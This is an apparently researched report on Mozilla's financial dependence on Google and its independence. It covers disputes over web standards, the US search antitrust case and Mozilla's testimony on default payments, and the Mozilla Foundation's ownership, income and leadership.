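Under Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, a website could ask the browser for proof from a third party, such as the maker of the operating system, that the visitor was using genuine software on a genuine device. Google hoped this would make fraud and automated traffic easier to detect. But a website could also use the check to turn away browsers or devices that the third party did not approve.

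It's FOSS reported that Brian Grinstead set out Mozilla's opposition and that two smaller browser makers, Brave and Vivaldi, also objected. Mozilla argued that anyone who follows the common standards should be able to take part in the web. It warned that the check could obstruct search engines, archives and tools for disabled people, all of which rely on software to read pages meant for humans. Google had suggested that browsers sometimes withhold the proof at random, so that websites could not require it. Mozilla thought this safeguard was unlikely to work.

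Google dropped the proposal for Chrome after hearing such feedback, according to its *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023). It planned instead to test a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps. The digital rights group EFF sees the original proposal as part of a years-long effort by Google to make modified versions of Android harder to use, which would mean Google gave up less than it seemed to when it dropped the Chrome version.

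Mozilla had its own reasons to object to these plans. Websites might have used Web Environment Integrity to shut out Firefox, and by 2022 Mozilla was working with Meta on a different approach to privacy in advertising. Apple, which receives far more money from Google than Mozilla does, also opposed Topics, so Mozilla's objections did not require unusual courage. They do show that Mozilla was willing to oppose Google publicly on matters that affected Google's advertising business.

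### Faults in Google's own websites

The best evidence that Mozilla held back comes from Johnathan Nightingale, who worked there for eight years from 2007 and became head of the Firefox group. In 2019, several years after leaving, he wrote on Twitter that Google had repeatedly put Firefox at a disadvantage once it had Chrome. He said that Chrome ads appeared beside searches for Firefox, that Gmail and Google Docs developed faults or ran slowly in Firefox, and that some Google demo sites wrongly blocked Firefox as incompatible.

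Nightingale said that whenever Mozilla complained, Google called the problem an accident and promised to fix it within two weeks. He recalled dozens of these incidents, perhaps hundreds. "I don't believe Google is that incompetent," he wrote in the thread quoted by ZDNet's *Former Mozilla exec*. He thought Google was stalling while Firefox lost users.

According to Computerworld, Google maintained that the compatibility problems were accidental. Nightingale's thread does not settle whether they were, because he described a pattern without documenting particular cases. Google's engineers may have tested their sites in Chrome first, which would produce many faults in Firefox without any plan to sabotage it. But Google had little reason to hurry the repairs, and Firefox lost users when repairs were slow, whether or not the faults were deliberate.

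Nightingale held Mozilla, not Google, responsible for Firefox's overall decline. The market figures partly support him. Firefox's share grew by a quarter between Chrome's launch in September 2008 and April 2010, and Computerworld calculated that Chrome later took far more users from Internet Explorer than from Firefox.

A dispute in Toronto, his home town, prompted Nightingale to speak out in 2019. A sister company of Google wanted to build a "smart city" district there. Critics had complained of delays and amateurish conduct, and Nightingale recognised the tactics.

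Nightingale said that Mozilla at first took its complaints to Google privately because the two companies were partners, and that people at Google kept assuring it they were on the same side. He said Mozilla "got outfoxed for a while" before it started to call the problem what it was. Money is the obvious explanation for Mozilla's earlier silence, and Nightingale did mention that the search deal had brought in 90% of Mozilla's income, according to Shaikh, in *Mozilla “Got Outfoxed” by Google*. But Computerworld's reporter, not Nightingale, wrote that Mozilla had hesitated to criticise Google because of the payments.

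These explanations overlap because the search deal made the companies partners. The deal gave Mozilla a contact at Google for its complaints and a reason not to raise them elsewhere.

In July 2018 Chris Peterson, while still a programme manager at Mozilla, publicly accused Google of making YouTube slower in Firefox by rebuilding the site with technology Firefox did not support. Google was again Mozilla's main source of income at the time. Peterson seems to have been speaking personally, so the episode shows that Mozilla's staff could criticise Google openly, but not that its management was willing to.

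### Was Mozilla harder on Microsoft?

Computerworld observed that Mozilla was more willing to attack Microsoft than Google. Mozilla publicly criticised Microsoft for making its Edge browser the default when people upgraded to Windows 10. It had also joined other companies in asking European regulators to stop Microsoft from using Windows to promote Internet Explorer.

Mozilla's later reports on operating systems and browsers are less lopsided. In 2022 it criticised Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft for steering people towards their own browsers. A report Mozilla commissioned in 2024 concentrated on how Microsoft pushed Windows users towards Edge.

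Google's payments may explain why Mozilla gave Microsoft more attention, but there are other possible reasons. Most desktop Firefox users run Windows, so Microsoft's behaviour affects them most directly, and a changed default is easier to prove than a deliberate fault in Gmail. Mozilla complained about Windows 10 in 2015, when Yahoo was paying to be Firefox's default search engine in the US. Mozilla could have risked a public quarrel with Google more easily then than at almost any other time, but there is little sign that it did. This suggests that habit, or the difficulty of proving the case, contributed to its silence.

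### The Foundation's layoffs in 2024

On 30 October 2024 Nabiha Syed, the Foundation's executive director, told staff that its advocacy and global programmes divisions were "no longer part of our structure". The Foundation cut about 30% of its team, or roughly 36 people, based on the earlier headcount of around 120 reported in *Mozilla is eliminating its advocacy division* (Del Valle, 2024).

Syed said the Foundation needed to focus and that this sometimes meant ending excellent work. The Foundation's spokesman, Brandon Borrman, said the aim was to "increase agility and impact" (Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*). Borrman denied that the Foundation was giving up advocacy and said it was reconsidering how to do it.

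The Foundation's later structure has teams for strategic initiatives, grants and education, but none for advocacy, which Mozilla still lists among the Foundation's activities. A charity can campaign without a dedicated team, for instance by paying other groups to do it. But the YouTube studies would be harder to repeat without one, because they needed people to build the software, recruit tens of thousands of volunteers and press the company for a response.

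Neither Mozilla's statements nor the news reports connected the layoffs with Google. The layoffs would have been a poor way to help Google, because the engineers who opposed its web plans worked on Firefox and kept their jobs in this round. An indirect connection is plausible. In August 2024 a US judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The ruling put Google's payments to Mozilla in doubt, and some of the Foundation's money comes from the Corporation. That would have been a good reason to save money, but nobody at Mozilla is known to have given it.

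### Criticism since the layoffs

Firefox's engineers have continued to oppose Google. In spring 2026 they objected to the Prompt API, which lets a web page send instructions to an AI model inside the browser. Jake Archibald of Mozilla warned of "severe negative consequences" for websites' ability to work across browsers, CyberInsider reported. Microsoft, Apple's WebKit team and the TAG also objected, but Google released the feature in Chrome on 5 May, according to Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* (2026). Nine days later, Google's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026) listed Chrome and Edge as supporting it, but not Firefox or Safari.

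Technical criticism of this kind is the most secure because it is part of making a browser. Mozilla has to decide whether to build each new feature into Firefox, and its engineers need to explain any refusal. Research on Google's other products also continued despite Mozilla's dependence on Google's money, but it relied on campaigning staff whom the Foundation later chose not to keep.

Mozilla was most cautious about its own dealings with Google. It took many of its complaints about Google's sites to Google privately, and it opposed a ban on Google's payments in court. It also doesn't seem to have studied Google's search engine as closely as it studied YouTube.

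## What did the antitrust case against Google show about Mozilla's independence?

Mozilla has opposed Google over YouTube and new web features, but in the US antitrust case it defended Google's right to keep paying it. Mozilla's finance chief testified that a ban on the payments could put Firefox out of business. The judge cited that danger when he refused to order a ban, and Google has since pointed to Mozilla's choice of search engine to defend itself.

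### The case against Google

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Another 38 jurisdictions, led by Colorado, brought a similar case, and the court combined the two. The plaintiffs objected to contracts under which Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. By 2021 these contracts cost Google $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

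After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law in the markets for general search and for the text advertisements shown with search results. According to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), he found that about half of all US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. Google's rivals had too few searches to learn from and could not catch up. Google also earned more from its searches than they did, and could outbid them for the next round of contracts.

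Mozilla was one of the companies Google paid, not a defendant. The implied payment to Mozilla for 2021 was less than 2% of Google's total.

### What Mehta decided about Firefox

Mozilla has always said that its search deals are not exclusive. Judge Mehta, using the word in a different sense, held that Google's browser agreements were exclusive because they made Google the only preset default, a setting users rarely change.

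Mehta's other findings were more favourable to Mozilla. He accepted that its agreement with Google had some benefits for competition, because Mozilla probably used the money to improve Firefox. Mozilla later quoted this passage back to him, and also quoted him as calling the effect of independent browsers' deals on search competition "negligible" and "marginal". Neither finding helped Google much. Google had argued that its payments produced better browsers, but it could have paid Mozilla without insisting on being the only default. Mehta rejected the defence because Google had not shown that the improvement required exclusivity.

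Months before the hearing on remedies, Mehta also accepted that Mozilla depended on Google's money. In January 2025 he wrote that Firefox "depends on Google's revenue share payments for its very survival". At a hearing in March he contrasted Mozilla with Apple, which had plenty of other income and would not go out of business without Google.

### Mozilla's argument against a payment ban

To restore competition, the enforcers sought to bar Google for ten years from paying browser and device makers to distribute its search engine. Mozilla responded in spring 2025 with testimony from its finance chief, Muhlheim, and a brief that formally supported neither side.

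Muhlheim called the proposed ban on search payments an "existential threat". It would have removed about 85% of Mozilla's US revenue. Mozilla might also have lost revenue from other countries because, as Mehta noted in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the ban did not distinguish between payments for US searches and payments for searches elsewhere.

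Because it has reserves, Mozilla faced the threat of a slow decline rather than a sudden closure. Muhlheim described a "downward spiral" in which lower income leads to a worse browser and fewer users, which reduces income again.

Mozilla also warned that it might have to give up its browser engine, Gecko. The only other major engines are Apple's WebKit and Google's Chromium. Microsoft abandoned its own engine and built Edge on Google's. Without Gecko, Apple and Google would have much more control over how the web works. Losing it would also weaken Mozilla's objections to Google's plans for the web, which carry weight largely because Mozilla has its own engine.

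Mozilla argued that these costs would bring very little gain for competition in search. Independent browsers, whose makers have no operating system or devices of their own, account for only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic. The enforcers' economist, Tasneem Chipty, expected that banning payments to them would shift just 0.6% of Google's market share to other search engines, while the whole ban could shift 31%. Mozilla therefore asked Mehta to exempt independent browsers from any ban.

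Others had already supported such an exemption. In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority suggested leaving small browsers out of any restriction on Google's default deals. DuckDuckGo agreed at the time, "because we support a diverse browser market". In 2021 Australia's competition regulator noted that exemptions for small distributors could help avoid unintended harm.

### How Firefox users reacted to Bing

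If Google could no longer pay, Mozilla could try to sell the default position to Microsoft. Mozilla had tested how its users would respond to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Before it left Yahoo in 2017, it switched some users' default from Google to Bing and found that they used Firefox's search boxes much less. It ran a similar experiment in 2021 and 2022, with these results:

- 35.5% of the users it switched to Bing changed to another search engine. About 26% went back to Google and 9% chose something else.
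- Of those who left Bing, 65% did so within a day.
- The 64.5% who stayed with Bing contributed much less to total searches and advertisement clicks than those who went back to Google.

The third result matters most for Mozilla's income, because it suggests that the people who search most are the likeliest to reject Bing.

After Mehta's 2024 ruling, Mozilla spent five months projecting what it would earn with Bing as the default on US desktop computers, which bring in about 80% of its US revenue. It forecast a steep fall over three years, but the figure is confidential. Mozilla expected the real loss to be larger, because the forecast left out phones and other countries and assumed that Microsoft would keep paying the same percentage. Mozilla wrote that Microsoft "would have all the leverage" with Google out of the bidding.

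Chipty's estimates give a rough idea of the size of the loss. Independent browsers' Google searches make up about 2% of all US searches. If 0.6% of the market moved, between a quarter and a third of those searches would go to another search engine. The rest would stay with Google, which could no longer pay for them. A new partner paying Google's rate would replace less than a third of Mozilla's US royalties. This is only a rough guide because Mehta found Chipty's forecast for the whole market too speculative, and Firefox users may not behave like other users.

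Mozilla had an interest in the result of the five-month study, and outsiders cannot check the confidential figures. But according to Mozilla, the enforcers never disputed the study's method or results, and the first Bing tests took place years before the lawsuit. Brian Provost, who runs Yahoo's search business, also supported Mozilla's point as a witness for the enforcers. He testified that Yahoo had dropped the idea of buying a browser because Yahoo's search engine would earn less in it than Google's.

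The tests were limited in a more basic way, because they measured how people accustomed to Google react to Bing as it is now. The enforcers wanted to give Google's rivals more searches so that the rivals could improve. Mehta had found that this was already happening on Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and is now nearly as good as Google. If so, many Firefox users may have left Bing out of habit, and a ban might gradually weaken that habit, though Mozilla could run out of money before then.

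### The government's answers

The enforcers suggested that Mozilla could make a deal with another search engine or sell more display advertising. They accepted that a ban might hurt the companies Google pays in the short term, but argued that these companies would gain in the long run as more search engines competed for their business. Chipty agreed that consumers might also suffer at first. She expected them to benefit eventually but could not say how long that would take.

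A ban on Google's payments would remove Mozilla's highest bidder before another had appeared, and economists for both sides thought that Google's rivals would probably pay less at first. Mozilla had enough reserves for about three years, so the delay before a comparable offer could decide whether it survived.

A ban was unlikely to prompt Mozilla to build its own search engine, though DuckDuckGo suggested it might. Muhlheim said Mozilla had never considered building one, and Apple, which is much richer, had judged it too difficult and risky.

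On appeal, the US Department of Justice argued more bluntly that the distributors' losses should not prevent an effective remedy. It said that a monopolist's partners often profit from payments meant to prevent competition, but that this does not make the payments good for competition. It described the distributors as dependent on a share of Google's monopoly profits and said that "weaning" them off the money would require them to change how they did business. It also argued that a court may not sacrifice competition in search to protect competition among browsers.

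Mozilla argued that losing an independent browser would do more damage than the ban would repair. It did not claim that the payments made search more competitive, and its survival is irrelevant if only the search market counts.

### The remedies ruling of September 2025

On 2 September 2025 Mehta barred Google for six years from making exclusive distribution deals. He also ordered it to share some data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and allowed it to keep paying for default positions.

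Google's partners did gain some freedom. Google can no longer make its payments depend on a commitment of more than one year, and it must let partners choose a different default for particular browsing modes, such as private browsing. Google's contract therefore cannot stop Mozilla from setting a different default in Firefox's private windows, but Mozilla still has a financial reason not to.

The one-year limit makes it easier for Mozilla to leave Google but makes its income less certain. Mozilla had already extended its contract by a year, to 1 December 2026. Neither company appears to have announced what replaced it.

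Mehta thought the reasons for a payment ban were "sound". A ban could push browser and phone makers to find other partners, and it might encourage Apple to build a search engine. But he expected that ending Google's payments would "almost certainly" cause substantial, and in some cases "crippling", harm to the companies that received them. Those companies could keep Google as the default and earn nothing, or choose a weaker search engine, annoy their users and probably earn less. If they kept Google, it would keep nearly all its searches and save billions of dollars.

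This last point is hard to reconcile with Google's behaviour. If Google could keep most of the searches without paying, it could have stopped paying at any time. The Justice Department argued on appeal that Google had never persuasively explained why it spent $26 billion a year on defaults that its rivals supposedly had no chance of winning. Still, Mozilla would lose money under a ban on the payments, whether or not Google benefited.

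Mehta listed the loss of small browser makers first among the possible harms. His starkest example was Muhlheim's warning, which he quoted, that Firefox could go out of business. He also thought Apple might develop fewer products, and phone makers and mobile networks might raise prices or cut features. Any of this would hurt consumers too. He cited a study that modelled Bing as the default in desktop browsers and predicted a large loss for consumers, because many people who preferred Google would never switch back.

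Mozilla's testimony helped Google, but Mehta would probably have reached the same result without it. Most of the money, and most of the harm he described, involved much larger companies. If Firefox had been his main concern, he could have exempted independent browsers from the ban, as Mozilla had asked. He did not discuss that option when explaining why he rejected the ban.

The ruling therefore gave Mozilla more than it had requested, but it was worth far more to others such as Apple, which receives roughly 40 times as much from Google as Mozilla does. The court let both payments continue partly because of the danger to Mozilla's small, charity-owned browser.

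Google may not be allowed to keep paying Mozilla indefinitely. Mehta was more willing to allow payments because AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars and might be able to compete with Google for distribution. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if his other remedies did not restore competition, so Mozilla's main income now depends partly on how well Google's competitors do without a ban.

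### The appeal

Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states followed in February, according to PYMNTS's *US Justice Department, States Challenge Google Antitrust Remedies in Appeal* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the 2024 ruling. In July, the enforcers asked the court to uphold that ruling but reverse Mehta's refusal to ban the payments, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported.

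The enforcers' main argument rests on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired another company's shares. A lower court had let du Pont keep them because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work.

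According to the US Department of Justice, Mehta skipped the first step by never deciding whether his remedies would restore competition without a payment ban. He admitted that continued payments might make the remedies less effective. The department asked the appeals court to send the question back to him under the correct legal test, so even if the enforcers win this point, Google's payments to Mozilla may not stop straight away.

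In a footnote to its brief, the department said that if a complete ban and a partial ban would both restore competition, a court could choose the one that did less harm to third parties. A partial ban could exempt independent browsers such as Mozilla's, and Chipty's 0.6% estimate suggests that this would be almost as effective as a complete ban. The department did not propose such an exemption.

Mozilla filed a brief with the appeals court in August 2026, repeating its earlier warnings and citing its research on Bing. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reported that Mozilla took no side in the wider case but said the evidence supported Mehta's decision on payments. Apple, Samsung and Motorola, which also receive money from Google, filed briefs too.

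Several groups asked the court to strengthen the remedies:

- The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued that Mehta had condemned payment for default positions in his first ruling and then left it in place in his second.
- The Knight-Georgetown Institute published a brief by eight economists, legal experts and technologists, who argued that better remedies were available.
- The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) accused Google of using default payments to dominate AI as it had dominated search.
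- The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* also called for an end to the payments.

DuckDuckGo's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Duck Duck Go, Inc* (2026) also supported the enforcers, six years after the company backed an exemption for Firefox. The two positions are compatible because a ban could include an exemption.

Much of this criticism concerns phones, and Mozilla is not the main target. The American Economic Liberties Project said Google should not be able to pay companies such as Apple and Samsung. In October the states warned that unless Google was banned from paying for defaults on phones, it would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

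The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October 2026, when the Justice Department filed its final brief. The department and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In early December the case was undecided, and Google could still legally pay Mozilla.

### Was Mozilla defending browsers or Google?

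Mozilla may have been defending competition among browsers in the case, as it said. Or, despite its public mission, it may have ended up testifying that Google, its main source of revenue, should be allowed to keep paying it.

Mozilla's conduct in 2025 mostly supports the first reading. It asked only for an exemption for independent browsers, and would not have objected if Google had lost the right to pay Apple. It also declined to help Google resist the proposals to share data and search results with competitors, which it would have opposed if it had simply been making Google's case. Mozilla said these proposals did not necessarily carry the same risks for browsers, and asked only for strong privacy protection.

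Mozilla told the court that its partnership with Google had never stopped it from criticising the company, and cited its YouTube research as proof. It has also kept campaigning for rules that would hurt Chrome, which comes on Android phones by default. In October 2026 it urged the UK regulator to require screens that let people choose a browser, according to *Mozilla urges UK watchdog to mandate browser choice screens alongside search* (Cubbins, 2026).

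Choice screens also provide some support for the second reading, because Mozilla did not want to be required to show Firefox users a similar screen for search engines. It argued, fairly, that the two cases differ because Apple, Google and Microsoft use their operating systems to promote their own browsers, whereas Mozilla does not own the search engine it promotes. Mozilla also pointed out that search choice screens in Europe had reduced Google's share by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. But the enforcers' plan would have barred Google from paying Mozilla even when a user picked Google from the screen, so Mozilla's position on each kind of screen matched its financial interest.

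Google has cited Mozilla in its own defense. When Google announced its appeal, Mulholland (2026) complained in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that the court had discounted "compelling testimony" from Apple and Mozilla about the quality of Google's search. In May, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google told the appeals court that the two companies "sensibly chose" it because it offered the best experience and the most advertising revenue. Google's appeal against the finding of illegal conduct concerns only its agreements with browser makers, so Mozilla's explanation for its choice now matters to liability as well as the remedy, and it helps Google argue that it did nothing wrong.

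On the day of the 2024 ruling, Fortune (2024) predicted that critics would argue against the ruling by citing the possible damage to Mozilla. Mozilla could hardly have prevented this, because it could not have asked for an exemption without giving a truthful account of its finances, which was bound to help Google.

No evidence has emerged that Google asked Mozilla to take its side. Mozilla certified that neither party had written its 2025 brief or contributed money intended to pay for it. This rules out direct sponsorship, though Google's royalties presumably help pay Mozilla's lawyers. Google had no need to ask, because Mozilla would have fought the loss of its main income anyway.

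Mozilla's 2026 brief is harder to explain as a defence of browsers alone, because it makes a claim about the search market. According to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026), Mozilla told the appeals court that Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct" and put rivals in a position to compete. The enforcers and several of Mozilla's usual allies dispute this, and Mehta had only expressed hope that AI companies would be able to compete with Google's payments.

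Mozilla had a legal reason to make a broader argument than it had in 2025. The appeals court was reviewing the whole refusal to ban payments, and the argument from du Pont would fail if the remedies were already effective. But in 2014 Mozilla's management had told its board that a deal with Google would support Google's dominance. In 2026, with no comparable offer from anyone else, Mozilla told the court that Google could keep buying default positions without preventing competition. It could have defended only the payments it received and left others to judge whether Google's payments in general prevented competition, as it largely had in 2025.

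## What did foundation ownership secure, and what could it not secure?

Foundation ownership kept Google and all other outsiders from controlling the Mozilla Corporation. It could not give the Corporation a second source of income, and it left the Mozilla Foundation relying mostly on money the Corporation earned from search. So the Foundation has had almost the same interest in the Google deal as the company it was supposed to oversee.

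### Who holds the votes

Google has paid Mozilla several billion dollars but has never owned a share of the Corporation. As a customer, it can decline to renew a contract, but it has no vote at shareholders' meetings and cannot appoint a director or dismiss the chief executive.

One director, Nicole Wong, was a vice president and deputy general counsel at Google before working in the Obama administration, according to Mozilla. She joined the Foundation's board in April 2017, when Yahoo was paying to be Firefox's default search engine in the US, so her appointment is poor evidence of Google's influence.

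Foundation ownership makes Mozilla much harder to buy than a small browser maker with ordinary shareholders. In 2016 the Norwegian company Opera sold its browser business to a group of Chinese investors for about $575 million. Anyone who wanted to buy Firefox would have to persuade the directors of a charity, who could not keep the proceeds for themselves.

That protection lasts only as long as the directors refuse to sell. California law generally lets a charity sell a company it owns at a fair price if the money stays in charitable use. The charity must notify the state's attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of substantially all its assets, but users and volunteers get no vote.

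Foundation ownership also allowed Mozilla to save. Mozilla reports that its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020 and that it has no debt. Over the same period it put $125 million into philanthropic programmes. Outside investors would probably have demanded some of that growth as dividends or share buybacks.

The Corporation has paid its owner dividends, though, and larger ones than the $2.5 million of 2012. The Libre News, a site about open-source software, concluded from the Foundation's 2023 tax return that most of some $35 million in investment income was dividends from the Corporation. The previous year looks similar. The Foundation's investment income rose from $0.5 million in 2021 to $20.9 million in 2022, according to the tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*. Ordinary returns cannot explain that jump, because the Foundation started 2022 with assets of only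 $77 million and it was a bad year for investors.

The Foundation almost certainly put $24 million into Mozilla Ventures and $10 million into Mozilla.ai in 2023, although The Libre News reported that it had received these sums from them. The Foundation's contributions from all sources came to $7.8 million that year, and Mozilla was still funding both of these young organisations. The two sums total $34 million, close to the size of the dividends, so the Foundation probably took profits out of the Corporation and invested them in the new ventures. If so, it had real power over money that Mozilla had already earned, and could move it from the browser business to start-ups and AI without asking any outside investor.

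### The Foundation's own income

In 2024 the Corporation paid the Foundation $22.6 million in licence fees for the Mozilla trademarks, which was 61% of the Foundation's own income of $37.2 million. The Corporation in turn gets most of its income from Google.

The Foundation once relied less on its subsidiary. The table shows the Foundation's income in millions of dollars, calculated from ProPublica's figures. "Programme services" is the tax form's heading for money a charity earns from its own activities. In 2023 and 2024 the licence fee made up nearly all of this income.

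| Year | Total income | Contributions | Programme services | Investment income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 19.3 | 12.6 (65%) | 6.3 (33%) | 0.4 (2%) |
| 2018 | 27.5 | 14.0 (51%) | 13.1 (48%) | 0.4 (1%) |
| 2021 | 30.7 | 9.9 (32%) | 20.2 (66%) | 0.5 (2%) |
| 2023 | 64.7 | 7.8 (12%) | 19.3 (30%) | 37.6 (58%) |
| 2024 | 37.2 | 6.5 (18%) | 23.9 (64%) | 6.8 (18%) |

Contributions have fallen by more than half since 2018, while programme income has nearly doubled. In 2023, the fee and dividends from the Corporation probably made up about four-fifths of the Foundation's income. Because the Corporation got most of its money from Google, a large part of the Foundation's budget came indirectly from search advertising.

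This gives the Foundation a reason not to overrule its subsidiary on Google. Ending the search deal would endanger most of the Foundation's budget, including its grants and staff salaries. Without the fee, the Foundation would have had $14.6 million in 2024 to cover spending of $41.2 million. Its net assets of $117.5 million would cover that gap for about 4.4 years, or less if those assets include stakes in subsidiaries that it could not easily sell.

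The 61% figure probably overstates the pressure from the fee alone. The fee is less than 4% of Mozilla's total spending, and the Corporation could keep paying it from reserves for years after losing Google. The Foundation's directors also had little personal stake in the fee. Most directors without a Mozilla salary received nothing for serving until 2022, and in 2024 they got between about $37,000 and $79,000 each.

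As a shareholder, the Foundation has more to lose than the fee. If Google stopped paying and the Corporation shrank, the Foundation would also lose its main means of influencing the web. A director who cared only about the mission might therefore vote to keep the deal, as might one who cared only about the budget, so outsiders can't tell which motive prevailed.

### Has the Foundation ever overruled the Corporation?

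Under the Mozilla Corporation's original bylaws, published by the Mozilla Foundation, the shareholder can act by written consent without calling a meeting. As sole shareholder, the Foundation could legally dismiss the Corporation's whole board and elect a new one by signing a document.

There is no public record of the Foundation doing this or reversing any decision about Firefox or search. Its known votes as shareholder are on administrative matters, such as the 2006 change to the clause on the number of directors. The Foundation also lists a second bylaw amendment among its governance papers.

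The lack of a recorded case doesn't prove that the Foundation always went along with the Corporation. A written consent can stay private, and directors who know the owner can remove them may drop a plan before it comes to a vote. The boards also shared members. Baker chaired the Foundation while she was running the Corporation, so she would have had a role on both sides of any disagreement between them.

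Thunderbird, the email program, is the nearest thing to an exception. Mozilla stopped most paid development of new features for it in 2012, and in 2015 Baker argued that it should separate from Firefox. The Foundation agreed in 2017 to remain Thunderbird's legal home, and in 2020 moved it into a new subsidiary, MZLA Technologies. The Libre News reports that donations more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, and that over 300,000 people gave in 2023.

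The Foundation preserved Thunderbird when the Corporation no longer wanted to develop it. This did not overrule the Corporation's leaders, who wanted Thunderbird moved elsewhere. The Foundation could afford to keep it because Thunderbird was small and its users were willing to pay for it. Firefox costs far more, and donations to the Foundation do not fund it.

### Who can hold the directors to the mission?

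Mozilla's *Doing for AI what we did for the web* (2025) says that Foundation ownership ensures its companies "will always prioritize the public interest". Ownership gives the Foundation's directors the power to require this, but very few people can make them use that power.

The Foundation has no members, so nobody outside it can vote out its board the way shareholders can at an ordinary company. California's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing its charitable purpose, and can sue directors who misuse a charity's assets, including its shares in a taxable company. Fellow directors can sue too, but donors, volunteers and users generally can't.

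The attorney general's oversight is a check on self-dealing more than on strategy. The attorney general would have an obvious case if the directors sold Firefox to a friend for a tenth of its value. But a court would be very unlikely to second-guess them for signing another contract with Google because they judged it best for Firefox. The attorney general is not known to have challenged any of Mozilla's search deals.

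Staff and volunteers have informal power. They can resign, complain in public or stop contributing code. Volunteers can also start their own version of the browser, and a few groups have. LibreWolf, for instance, is a version of Firefox with stricter privacy settings. But these projects rely on Mozilla's engineers to keep Gecko secure and up to date, so they put little pressure on the board.

Millions of users have left Firefox, which hurts the Corporation but is a clumsy way of holding its directors to account. Someone who leaves because Firefox is too close to Google reduces Mozilla's income just as much as someone who leaves because a website didn't work, and both leave Mozilla with less money to become independent.

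### The resignation of Brendan Eich

Public pressure forced out the Corporation's chief executive in 2014. Brendan Eich had been promoted to the job in March from chief technology officer. In 2008 he had given $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. Several Foundation employees posted on Twitter that he should step down.

Three of the six board members also left around that time. News reports linked their departure to the choice of Eich, while Mozilla said they had a variety of reasons. On 1 April the dating site OkCupid began showing Firefox users a message urging them to switch browsers. Two days later Mozilla announced that Eich was resigning as chief executive, after less than two weeks in the job, and leaving the Foundation's board.

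According to Mozilla, Eich chose to resign, and the board had tried to keep him in another role. Officially, then, the foundation did not remove the head of its subsidiary. The pressure came from staff, users and another company, none of whom had a vote.

The episode shows that a mission-bound firm can be unusually vulnerable to reputational damage. Mozilla relied on volunteers and on users who chose Firefox partly for its values, so a boycott threatened it more than it would most software companies. Critics of the campaign argued that people should not lose their jobs over past political donations.

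The revolt over Eich's donation is a poor model for controlling a company's dependence on a commercial partner. The donation was a single, easily understood fact about one person, and his critics had a clear demand. A search contract is confidential, its effects on Firefox are disputed, and many users prefer Google anyway. No comparable revolt has forced Mozilla to change its relationship with Google.

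### Executive pay while Firefox shrank

The dispute over Mitchell Baker's pay lasted longer and had less effect. Baker received $1.1 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2018 and $6.9 million in 2022, according to ProPublica. She became interim chief executive in December 2019 and took the job permanently the following April, so part of the rise came before her promotion. Her pay more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, just after Mozilla laid off about 320 people.

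Mozilla's search royalties grew by about a fifth between 2018 and 2022, while Baker's pay almost tripled and Firefox kept losing users. She stepped down as chief executive in February 2024 but received $6.1 million that year, nearly as much as the Foundation raised in contributions. The filings do not itemize this sum, which may include bonuses for earlier work or payments linked to her departure.

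The Libre News defended the salary by citing a survey of chief executives at companies backed by private equity. Those running firms with revenue above $500 million got roughly $1.4 million a year in salary and cash bonus, plus long-term share awards worth $13 million on average. The Corporation offers no shares, so the site thought a larger cash payment was reasonable. The comparison makes Mozilla's salary look somewhat more reasonable than it should, because share awards are worth little if a company does badly, and private-equity firms give them to managers whose main task is to raise the value of the business.

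The Corporation paid Baker's salary, mostly out of search income, although some critics assumed that donors paid it. This raises a different problem, because for years she chaired the board of the Foundation, which owned the Corporation, while drawing her whole income from the Corporation. She presumably did not vote on her own pay, but the Foundation board could at any time dismiss the directors who set it.

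US tax law penalises charities that pay insiders more than is reasonable, even through a subsidiary. But it also allows comparisons with for-profit companies, which makes high pay fairly easy to defend. There is no sign that the tax authorities objected to Baker's pay. Mozilla's critics could only complain, whereas investors in a company with shareholders could have voted against the board.

### New leaders and a new owner

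Between 2024 and 2026, Mozilla replaced most of its top leaders. Laura Chambers, a member of the Corporation's board, took over from Baker as interim chief executive in February 2024. According to Mozilla, Baker left the boards of both the Foundation and the Corporation in 2025. Her departure ended two decades in which one of Mozilla's founders sat on both boards. When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive that December, Chambers returned to the Corporation's board, where she served with Mark Surman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025).

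Nobody has shown that the Foundation forced Baker out, and Mozilla thanked her warmly. Her departure removed the most obvious overlap between owner and company, but Surman, who had led the Foundation for 15 years, now holds positions throughout the group.

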